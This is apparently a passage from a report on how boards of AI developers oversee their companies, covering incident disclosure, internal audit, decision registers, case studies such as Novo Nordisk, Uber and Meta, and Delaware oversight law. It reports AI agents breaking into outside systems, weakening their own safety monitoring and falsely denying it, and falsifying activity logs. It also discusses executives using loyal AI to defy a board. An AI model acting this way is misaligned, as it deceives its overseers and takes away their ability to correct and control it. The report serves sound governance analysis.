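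OpenAI stopped all training of the research model on July 25. By mid-August, it had also paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run of this type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These were expensive decisions, and OpenAI has not made clear whether the committee or Altman made them. If the committee ordered any of them over management's objections, it has more power in practice than most outsiders think, but if Altman ordered all of them, they reveal little about the committee.

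The outside investigation did not settle this either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack but not the sightings in May, the alert in June or anything managers told directors afterwards.

Even less is known about two other incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have taken that long to discover the breach, or managers may have known and waited to report it. If they waited, it matters whether the directors also knew.

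In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases are a particular problem for directors, because the reports they receive ultimately depend on that monitoring.

| Incident | When outsiders learned | When directors learned | What directors did |
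|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | July | No public date | The committee's process covered the repairs; the result is not public |
| Medicare portal breach, June | September | No public date | Nothing known |
| Weakened monitoring, reported as recent in October | October | No public date | Nothing known |

The directors may have heard of all three within hours, but without public dates, outsiders can't tell whether they failed. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

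California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, a director who relied on the public list would have known of about a third of the incidents, though the committee may have had the full list.

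Anthropic also found its incidents late. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It could not have told its directors or trustees about these cases before the search. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the search but not what the directors or trustees did in response.

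### Leaders who need nobody's consent

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on labour more than knowledge. It points out that people seizing power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to do work that they could refuse to do. If AI systems could do this work, a few leaders could act without persuading anyone else. The paper is mainly about taking over a state, but its reasoning also applies to a chief executive who wants to defy a board.

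Suppose the directors order a halt to the training of a dangerous model. Today, the chief executive could ignore the order only if engineers kept the training going, finance staff kept paying for it and security staff kept the directors' representatives out. Any of them could refuse or call a director. If AI agents did all three jobs, the chief executive might need only a few trusted deputies, and the directors might not find out for weeks that the training had continued.

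This depends on three premises. AI has to be able to do nearly all the work, including work that now requires judgment. It has to obey these particular leaders even when the company or the law forbids what they ask. Davidson and colleagues think leaders could arrange this openly or build in a hidden loyalty during training. The leaders also need better access to the most capable systems than anyone who might oppose them, which is plausible if those systems stay inside the company.

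The premise that AI would obey the executive is the weakest at present. In July, OpenAI's agents broke rules without being told to, and the company struggled to keep them out of its own systems. An executive who relied on similar agents to defy a board could not be sure they would obey. Developers can also train models to refuse such orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. But more reliable AI could make this scenario more likely if the people who direct its training also decide whom it obeys.

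A company also depends on people it doesn't employ. Anthropic and OpenAI run their systems largely on other companies' computers, and a bank that receives a valid board resolution will normally stop taking instructions from a dismissed chief executive, even if AI has replaced the company's staff. This check is weaker if the directors don't know they need to call the bank, or if a computing supplier owns shares in the company and prefers the chief executive's plan.

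### Fewer people on both sides

Automation could also help a board when staff oppose it. In the 2023 revolt, fewer than 70 of OpenAI's employees did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Suppose the company had needed at least 500 people to keep operating. If everyone who signed had left, the directors could not have held out. If AI had reduced the number needed to 50, the remaining staff might have been enough, provided they had the right skills.

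But a chief executive who wanted to defy the board would also need only 50 people instead of 500, and he would probably have hired most of them. Automation makes it easier for either side to manage without the rest of the staff, so the advantage goes to whoever can direct the AI agents on the day of the dispute. If a successor can take control of the agents within an hour, the directors can dismiss the chief executive without fearing a walkout. If only he and his deputies have access to them, the directors might dismiss him and then be unable to run the company.

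A board can prepare for this while relations are good. It could require any change in who controls the agents to have the approval of two people, one of whom is appointed by the directors and can be dismissed only by them. It could also have agents refuse instructions from anyone the board has removed. Such rules are little burden while nobody is trying to break them, but a chief executive who expects a fight has a strong reason to resist them.

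The board would also lose employees who notice problems, a loss that a successor could not reverse. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were uneasy about tests they had seen or heard about at work. If agents had been running those tests for other agents, perhaps nobody would have felt uneasy. An agent could report problems too, but the one that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring would have been an unreliable source.

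### Directors with AI of their own

AI can also help directors understand more. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 141,000 test records Anthropic searched would need 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. An AI system can search that many quickly. A committee of part-time directors could have one check every security alert since its last meeting and list those that staff closed without explanation.

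In Aghion and Tirole's terms, AI tools make it easier for the board to inform itself, so it should inquire more and defer to management less. But managers can use the same tools, and they work with the company's systems all day. The directors' position improves only if AI narrows the gap between what they know and what managers know, which is more likely when the directors choose what to search for.

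Directors would also need records that nobody had altered. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that agents falsified their own activity logs during the July tests. Directors should get records from a system that the agents cannot change, and preferably use another developer's model to read them, since the company's own models might share the same faults. Even then, someone has to know what to look for. OpenAI got better at finding this kind of behaviour in its old records after seeing it in the break-in.

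### Internal auditors who report to the board

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works and reports directly to the board. This would give directors information that does not go through management. The team's role differs from that of an outside organisation such as METR testing a particular model.

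Schuett bases the proposal on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the people who make and sell a product, and they manage its risks. The second is specialists, such as a safety team, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who take no part in the work of the other two lines and so can assess it impartially for the board. At OpenAI, the third line would be a team that reported to the Safety and Security Committee and checked the work of both the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group.

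In the earlier example, 51% of serious warnings reached the committee. If auditors had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the share would rise to about 76%, because both routes would fail only about 24% of the time (0.49 × 0.5). The improvement is smaller if the routes fail for the same reason. Auditors who read the June 27 alert might have misunderstood it just as the on-call staff did.

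The auditors might not have read the alert in time either. If OpenAI had 400 alerts in a quarter and auditors checked 40 at random, they would have had a one in ten chance of picking that one, and the break-in began only two weeks later. It would be better to conduct a weekly review of every case in which an agent reached the internet without permission. Auditors are more likely to prevent the next incident than the current one, for instance by finding that staff on call have no clear rule for when to stop a test.

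The auditors could also receive complaints. The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives could have told the auditors too, whose job would have been to inform the directors. Schuett cites research linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though careful companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that audits slow work, that the team's value depends on its members' ability and that senior managers can gain influence over it. The directors should therefore appoint and dismiss the team's head and set the team's pay.

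### Approval before internal use

Stix and colleagues want companies to oversee a powerful system before their own staff begin using it. They propose an Internal Deployment Team to monitor how people use the system and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about who may use it and for what. Mikita Balesni, a co-author, was one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

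A company could go further and require its directors to approve internal use of its most capable models. Directors could not review every experiment, but they could approve conditions for a type of model. For example, a model that is good at hacking might run only under constant monitoring, with an automatic stop if it reached the internet. The automatic stop matters because agents can do harm before directors can meet. OpenAI's agents first got back onto the internet on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

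A rule that covered only internal deployment might have missed the July incident, because the agents were taking a test and nobody had decided to put them to work. But OpenAI's staff did decide on July 7 to restart the tests, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. If restarting after a breach had required the committee's consent, directors would have considered the restart four days before the break-in. They might well have agreed, since staff believed they had fixed the problem, but someone would have had to explain to them why the agents had been messaging one another.

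OpenAI is drawing up rules on who may pause a system after an incident like this and who may approve restarting it. The outline in its technical report doesn't assign either decision to the directors. Giving the committee a vote on restarts after the most serious incidents would be a small change, and the votes would happen often enough to show whether the committee ever refuses.

### A public register of decisions

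Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record important decisions before anyone acts on them. Each entry would show who made the decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened next. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, but not the names of the people who objected.

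For June 27, the entry might have said that staff had found agents misusing an internal service, that nobody had argued for stopping the test, and that the company could stop it at any time. Writing down that nobody had argued for stopping might have prompted someone to ask whether anybody should. Putting a junior employee's name beside the decision would also have been uncomfortable. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a senior person to be responsible for each decision, so the staff on call would have had to wake one up.

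Their proposal also includes a register of AI agents that lists each agent's owner, purpose and expiry date. Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a new model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every three months and each check takes three months. If AI helps it build one every two months but checking still takes three, it will build six models in a year and its reviewers will finish checking four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They want the company to state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step, though they don't think checking must always be faster than building.

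A register can become a formality. Staff may add objections after the decision is made, or leave out small decisions that later turn out to matter. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They acknowledge that no theory they draw on shows their measures will work. Still, a developer could try a register for six months at little cost and count how many decisions changed after someone objected.

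### Dates and drills

A company could show whether its directors are keeping up by publishing four dates for every serious incident: when the first sign appeared, when staff understood it, when senior management heard, and when the directors heard. OpenAI has published the first two for the Hugging Face break-in. If most of the delay comes before staff understand what they are seeing, the company needs better monitoring, and new reporting lines to the board will help little. If staff and managers understand quickly but directors hear weeks later, the problem is getting information to the directors, which auditors could help solve.

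Several years of these dates would help test the claim that more capable AI leaves boards uninformed. The claim would look weak if directors still heard of serious incidents within a day or two after systems became much more capable. A growing delay would support it, especially if the delay was longest for models the company used only internally.

The effect of automation is harder to observe, because no chief executive is known to have used AI agents to defy a board. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an unused and untested power to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact". A board could test its power with a drill. The directors would order a halt to a large but unimportant training run on a day that managers did not know in advance. They would do this without the chief executive's help, while an outside evaluator watched. They would record how long the halt took, how many employees had to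 cooperate and whether anyone could have quietly restarted the run. If the directors could still stop the run within an hour after agents had taken over most of the engineering, automation would not have put the company beyond their control. If they had to ask the chief executive's deputies for the passwords, they would discover that dependence before an emergency.

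## What older companies show about control at large scale

Older companies have had real fights over control, some of them after they had grown rich, whereas a drill tests a board's power when nobody is seriously resisting. The question is whether the body with formal authority used it when the company was large and successful, and whether the decision stuck. That body was a foundation at Novo Nordisk, a founder at Meta and a parent company at DeepMind. At Uber and WeWork, investors beat founders who had more votes.

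### Companies owned by foundations

A nonprofit that controls a huge business, as the OpenAI Foundation does, is rare in America but common in northern Europe. An industrial foundation is an independent nonprofit that owns a company, and its main goal is usually the company's survival. The foundation has no owners who could demand dividends from it. Industrial foundations own Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland, and Denmark has enough of them for statistical comparisons.

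*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the study also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

A foundation-owned company had an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Thomsen and colleagues say this is partly because founders typically donate companies that already exist, so businesses that fail young never become foundation-owned. Compared with family-owned companies, foundation-owned ones did not have a statistically significantly lower chance of closing or being absorbed in a given year.

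The figures on managers are more useful for judging control. After allowing for the number of managers, company size, profits and industry, foundation-owned companies lost about 0.07 fewer senior managers a year than other companies. That is a large difference, since the average company lost only 0.07 a year. But the difference disappeared after an operating loss, which raised departures by about 0.03 at other companies and 0.11 at foundation-owned ones. Foundations seem to leave managers alone while the company makes money and to act quickly when it doesn't.

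That reading has two weaknesses. The extra reaction to losses was not statistically significant among companies with at least 100 employees, the ones most like an AI developer. The data also don't record whether a manager resigned or was pushed out.

Low turnover could be a sign of patience, or equally of a foundation that isn't paying attention. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023), which uses Danish data from the same years, mentions that people have taken shorter tenures among American chief executives as evidence of short-term thinking, which would favor the first reading. The response to losses also suggests that the average foundation pays attention to money, but the study doesn't measure whether foundations stopped managers from harming the public.

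Industrial foundations also helped pay for the research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added an acknowledgement missing from the original article. The acknowledgement lists nine foundations as funders, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

### Novo Nordisk's board, 2025

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, employs about 78,500 people. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it through an investment company, Novo Holdings. The foundation says it owns more than 25% of the shares and has more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board* puts its share of the votes at 77%. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar ownership stake in OpenAI, at 26%.

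Novo Nordisk grew very fast and then got into trouble. Its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, resigned in May 2025 after its shares had fallen more than 53%, according to Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025). His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August with the job of reviving Wegovy sales, Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* reports.

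The foundation and the company's directors then disagreed about who should sit on the board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep the board as it was, while the foundation wanted to replace many of the directors. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk’s Chair, Vice Chair, Stepping Down in Board Shake-Up* quotes a statement in which the company's chairman, Helge Lund, said that the two sides had failed to reach a common understanding and that the board, given the foundation's majority of the votes, had decided to call a shareholders' meeting to elect new directors.

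Lund announced this on October 21, 2025. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), he and six other directors stepped down at the meeting on November 14, and shareholders elected four new ones. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, became chairman of the company's board. Only Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, and the four directors elected by employees kept their seats.

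A foundation with about a quarter of the shares in a very large listed company replaced most of the company's board in 24 days. The directors who disagreed resigned before the foundation could outvote them. Nobody could have reversed the decision without the foundation's own votes.

But the foundation acted for commercial reasons, and management had no cause to resist. The foundation said it fully supported Doustdar and his plans, and that Sørensen's first task was to help the company grow again. On this evidence, Fried and Reiter were right not to count the foundation as a mission guardian.

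It would be harder for a foundation to withdraw a profitable drug because of a rare side effect that the chief executive considered acceptable. The foundation could replace the board just as fast, but the new directors would need managers willing to withdraw the drug, and the foundation would be cutting its own income.

Novo's experience suggests that disagreements between a foundation and its company are less likely to become public at OpenAI, where most directors sit on both boards. Before November 2025, Novo's foundation and company had different chairmen, and their disagreement became public because two separate groups wanted different things. The boards became closer when Sørensen, the foundation's chairman, was elected to chair the company too. He plans to stay for two or three years and find a successor. According to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep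 divisions over leadership*, he told investors that sharing a chairman was "not at all" the kind of governance the foundation wanted in future.

### Investors against founders at Uber and WeWork

In June 2017, five investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark demanded the resignation of Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber. A former engineer had described sexual harassment at the company, and Alphabet's self-driving car business, Waymo, was suing it over trade secrets. The investors had about 40% of the votes, while press reports at the time gave Kalanick and two allies a majority. He resigned the day they demanded it, even though they could not have voted him out.

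Kalanick stayed on the board, though, with a right to fill two more seats. Benchmark sued him in August, claiming he had obtained this right by misleading investors. In late September he filled both seats without consulting the other directors. Within days the board approved a plan to abolish the extra votes that he and other early shareholders had. The plan was tied to a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank and took effect when the deal closed in January 2018. His resignation took a day, but the investors had to wait months before they could be confident that he would not regain control.

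Adam Neumann, the founder of the shared-office company WeWork, had firmer control. When WeWork published its prospectus in August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each, which gave him a majority of the votes. Investors had valued the company at $47 billion that January. But the prospectus revealed a loss of about $900 million in six months and several business dealings between Neumann and the company, and by September its bankers were discussing a value below $20 billion. WeWork postponed its stock market listing and lost access to a bank loan of up to $6 billion that depended on it.

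Neumann could have used his votes to replace any director who opposed him, but he would then have controlled a company that was running out of money to pay its landlords. He resigned as chief executive on September 24 and accepted a cut to three votes per share, which cost him his majority. SoftBank, already the largest investor, took control in October with a rescue worth several billion dollars. It also offered Neumann a package worth up to $1.7 billion in return for his cooperation. He never regained control of the company, and an attempt to buy it out of bankruptcy in 2024 failed.

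At both companies, the founder had the votes, but investors decided whether the company could carry on as planned. If a company has $2 billion in the bank and spends $250 million a month more than it takes in, it will run out of money in eight months. Raising a new round of funding might take six months, so investors who refuse to take part can force a decision within about two. Once the company takes in more cash than it spends, they can refuse for years without forcing a decision.

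Uber had enough cash for the near term in 2017, but it had lost about $2.8 billion the year before, and its backers expected a listing that would let them sell their shares. A planned listing gives investors a second kind of leverage, because the founder needs banks to sell the shares and new investors to buy them, and both groups can see in the prospectus what is being sold. This leverage weakens after the listing, because the company keeps the money it raised. A shareholder who dislikes the founder can sell to someone else, but the founder still has as many votes as before.

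New investors have also become less inclined to object to founder control. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. He cites Jay Ritter's finding that, since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors who have made money from founder-controlled companies have little reason to refuse that control, though these returns don't show that extra votes improve a business. The founders most able to demand extra votes are probably those whose companies already look best.

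Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and its operations bring in more cash than they use. Its investors have therefore lost most of the leverage that investors in Uber and WeWork had. OpenAI is still raising money and preparing to list, so its investors could probably force a change of leadership in a crisis, whatever the Foundation's formal authority.

Investors might not use their leverage to make a company more cautious. Uber's investors moved against Kalanick when his conduct threatened the value of their shares, and WeWork's investors moved against its founder when the listing collapsed. If either founder had been making his investors rich by risking other people's safety, they would have had the same leverage but probably would not have wanted to use it.

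### Meta's shareholder votes

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, no longer needs his shareholders' money, so outside shareholders can't use it as leverage. They put proposals to the annual meeting every year, most of which ask the board to publish a report or change a policy, but Zuckerberg's shares carry so many votes that no proposal can pass without his support.

In May 2026, Meta shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes for it and 3.65 billion against. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by the pseudonymous Mr. CorpGov, subtracts Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the total against. That leaves about 229 million votes against, so other shareholders' votes favored the proposal by nearly six to one.

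The table shows the results for several proposals with and without the founder's votes. The 2025 figures come from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and assume that holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to Zuckerberg, cast all their votes against the proposals.

| Proposal | Year | Votes in favour | In favour without the founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 2025 | 25.8% | 82.5% |
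| One vote per share | 2026 | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 2026 | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results by class of share | 2026 | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on harm to children | 2025 | 13.4% | 43% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 2026 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection review of AI chatbots | 2026 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 2026 | 3.4% | 11.1% |

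The figures are estimates because Meta doesn't publish how each share class voted. In its *PRE-declaration* (2026), the pension investor Railpen considers such disclosure cheap and useful, and concludes that the two 2025 proposals on the share structure probably had majority support among independent holders. According to the text of the 2026 proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, 88% of outside shareholders wanted equal votes in 2025, but the filing implies a figure closer to 82.5%.

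The founder's votes settle the board's own proposals too. In 2025, Meta asked shareholders how often they wanted an advisory vote on executive pay. On the same assumption about Class B, about 93% of the other votes favored holding one every year. Zuckerberg's side favored every three years, and the board adopted that schedule, citing the result. A new share plan for employees passed at the same meeting, although about 79% of the other votes opposed it.

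Directors also depend on Zuckerberg. Without his votes, John Elkann would have had only 44.6% support in 2026, and Peggy Alford, who chairs the pay and nominations committee, would have had 56.3%. Both were safely re-elected. Directors in that position can keep their seats without the support of most of the company's other investors, but they probably can't displease Zuckerberg for long.

The usual complaint about founder control applies less to the proposals in the lower half of the table. Zuckerberg's votes defeated proposals about power and pay that most other holders wanted, but they did not decide the proposals about children, data or chatbots, which most other holders also rejected. If every share had carried one vote in 2025, the proposal for a report on harm to children would have had about 35% support, since Zuckerberg would still have had some 340 million votes to cast against it.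 Some holders may have thought the proposal badly drafted or the report unnecessary. Still, giving outside shareholders control of Meta would have let them dismiss its chief executive long before it changed what the company does about safety.

Meta's investors have stopped Zuckerberg on one important matter. In 2016, the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. Anthropic's founders have since obtained much the same arrangement through their Class F share, before the company had any public shareholders who could object.

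### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind tried to secure independent oversight by contract. The London company was founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered money and computing power that a small company could not match.

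Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and his colleagues negotiated conditions for the sale. 9to5Google, summarising the *1843* article, reports that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created.

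On paper, this was more control than OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust has today, since neither has sole control of a technology. But the companies that made the agreement published neither its text nor the names of the board's members. Most of the 25 people who spoke to *1843* did so anonymously, so outsiders know the terms only secondhand.

DeepMind's managers evidently did not think the agreement was enough, because they spent years asking for more. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that they proposed, among other options, a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* first reported in *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review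 DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

This reverses the usual roles, since DeepMind's managers wanted someone to be able to constrain them and Google, the owner, refused. Google had the formal authority to refuse and has not had to back down. DeepMind's researchers could have resigned together, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to do, but they did not.

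The timing of the bargaining explains much of what happened. In 2013 Google wanted what DeepMind had, and DeepMind could still refuse to sell. After the sale, Google owned the company and paid for its research, and DeepMind's managers could offer only their continued goodwill. The original promise also depended on the creation of AGI, which nobody has defined precisely. The ethics board would have had nothing to control until both sides agreed that AGI had been created.

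The agreement would also have been hard to enforce, because the party with a reason to complain if Google broke it was a company that Google owned and whose directors Google could replace. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could at least sue Unilever. A promise to the public needs someone outside the buyer's control who can enforce it and has the money to pay a lawyer.

The agreement may still bind Google and could matter if DeepMind built AGI tomorrow. Neither side has said so publicly. Google could settle the question by publishing the text.

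### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had the votes | What set off the conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | The foundation, with about a quarter of the shares | A fallen share price and weak sales | Seven directors left within 24 days |
| Uber, 2017 | The founder and his allies | Scandals, with a listing expected | The founder resigned, then lost his extra votes |
| WeWork, 2019 | The founder | A failed listing and a shortage of cash | The founder resigned and was offered a large payment |
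| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | The founder | Outside holders wanted equal votes | The founder's votes defeated them |
| DeepMind, 2014 to 2021 | Google | Managers wanted independent oversight | Google ended the talks |

Votes decided the outcome at Novo Nordisk and Meta, which could fund themselves, but not at Uber and WeWork, where the founders needed outside money. On this evidence, formal authority becomes more useful to whoever has it as a company grows richer. At Anthropic, that would apply to both the founders and the trust, so we could not predict from the company's wealth alone which of them would win a dispute.

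Five cases are weak evidence, and staff played a smaller part in them than they did at OpenAI. None of these companies faced nearly all its staff threatening to join a rival within days. Novo Nordisk's foundation supported the company's chief executive, so the case doesn't show whether its scientists would have followed one who was dismissed.

People also remember these cases because they were dramatic. Suppose that boards and chief executives clash at 100 companies. At 70 of them, the chief executive backs down in private. The other 30 disputes become public, and the board loses 20. Anyone who relied on newspapers would conclude that boards lose two-thirds of disputes, although they won 80 of the 100. The bias could run the other way if chief executives usually win in private, and nobody has counted how private disputes end.

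Few of the disputes set safety against profit. Novo Nordisk's foundation wanted more growth, and Uber's and WeWork's investors wanted to protect their money. DeepMind's managers were worried about a technology that did not yet exist. Ben & Jerry's guardians acted against profit, but over a political question, and they lost. Boeing faced a conflict between safety and deadlines, and shareholders sued its directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX airliner, accusing them of failing to look for that conflict.

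A better study would start from a list of companies, such as Denmark's register of industrial foundations, instead of a list of disputes. For every large company on the register, a researcher could ask the foundation's directors, in confidence, when they last opposed a plan that management expected to be profitable, why they opposed it, and whether the plan was still blocked two years later. Even 50 honest answers would include cases that newspapers never reported, both where the directors prevailed and where they gave in.

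## Whether courts, attorneys general and regulators can back up a board

Directors who have the votes to stop management may prefer not to use them. They may like the chief executive, share his optimism or dread the fight. A stockholder, a judge or a public official would then have to push them to act, or at least give them an argument that management cannot dismiss. These outsiders have no engineers who could leave for Microsoft. But each can enforce only certain duties, and no one can enforce some of the promises AI companies make.

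| Duty or promise | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing profit and public benefit | Stockholders above a minimum holding | Directors of a PBC |
| Monitoring critical risks | Stockholders suing on the company's behalf | Directors of a Delaware corporation |
| The OpenAI Foundation's charitable purpose and the 2025 agreements | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The Foundation, its directors and OpenAI |
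| Consumer protection and public nuisance law | State attorneys general and some private groups | Any AI company |
| The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | The six companies that signed it |

### Stockholders who sue over the public benefit

Delaware lets stockholders sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. OpenAI is not yet listed, so at its $852 billion valuation the plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of stock. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, about 20,600 shares would have been enough. A campaign group with one rich donor could afford that, so a listing lets far more people take directors to court.

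Suppose Anthropic's board approves a model that some of its staff consider dangerous. The directors read a long assessment, discuss it for two hours and record that an early release will help customers and pay for safety research. Plaintiffs who challenged the decision would probably lose, because under the standard that protected MPower's directors they would have to show that no sensible person could have approved it. Even if they proved that, they might win only a court order. Unless the charter says otherwise, the statute lets a company shield directors with no conflict of interest from damages for balancing competing interests poorly.

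The law allows the board of a public benefit corporation to be careful, but it does very little to make a reluctant board act carefully. The public has no right to sue over how the board balances profit against the public interest. A stockholder who sued on the public's behalf would have to pay the lawyers and, if the suit succeeded, would own part of a less profitable company.

### The duty to monitor, and Boeing

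Stockholders have a better chance of winning a lawsuit when directors never looked for the danger. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to learn of serious problems in the company, a duty known as Caremark after a 1996 case. Stockholders can win by proving that the directors set up no reporting system, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. The directors must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, and for two decades courts dismissed most of these suits early.

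In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The court thought that because the company sold only ice cream, its directors should have had some system for checking that it was safe to eat.

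Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The stockholders, led by public pension funds from New York and Colorado, reconstructed what the board had discussed from company records they had a legal right to inspect. They alleged that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers had no instructions to report serious safety problems to the directors. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mainly financial.

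In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against Boeing's directors. A judge has to assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so she did not find anyone liable. She held that those facts would support both kinds of Caremark claim. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and that after the first crash it treated the accident mostly as a threat to Boeing's reputation when it should have asked whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

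The two sides settled two months later for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, on whose behalf the stockholders had sued, and the directors paid nothing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson for employees who help certify its aircraft. The suit was one of the most successful of its kind and changed the board's membership and agenda, but Boeing still had serious trouble building safe aircraft. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in mid-flight, and investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing.

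### Whether the duty covers AI safety

OpenAI's directors could answer a Caremark claim by pointing to their safety committee and its chairman's knowledge of the subject, both of which Boeing's board lacked. A plaintiff might reply that the committee oversaw releases while the danger arose in internal tests, much as Boeing's audit committee had overseen finances rather than safety. That argument is reasonable, but it would probably fail if minutes showed that the committee had asked about internal testing even occasionally.

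To show that the directors ignored warnings, a plaintiff would first have to prove that they received them. If news of OpenAI's agents never got past the staff on call, the directors did not ignore it. Bad communication inside a company can protect its directors in court, provided they made an honest attempt to improve it.

Delaware judges are also more willing to apply the duty to broken laws than to business risks that turned out badly. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. Makers of food and aircraft must follow detailed federal safety rules, while much of what AI companies do about safety is voluntary. California's SB 53 has begun to change this by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that knowingly let managers ignore the framework would be letting them break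 the law, which is the kind of failure Caremark covers best.

But each company writes its own framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compares OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework with the document the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The older one commits OpenAI to working with outside testers and covers models used only inside the company. The newer one says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input and mostly covers models it releases. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 only for breaking the newer one. A company that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing a shorter document.

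If a Caremark suit did succeed against an AI company's directors, the damages would reflect what the company had lost. If a disaster cost the public $100 billion and the company $1 billion, the damages would be based on the $1 billion. The Caremark duty gives directors a personal reason to ask questions, but it doesn't oblige them to refuse a lawful plan once they have heard the answers.

### What the attorneys general won from OpenAI

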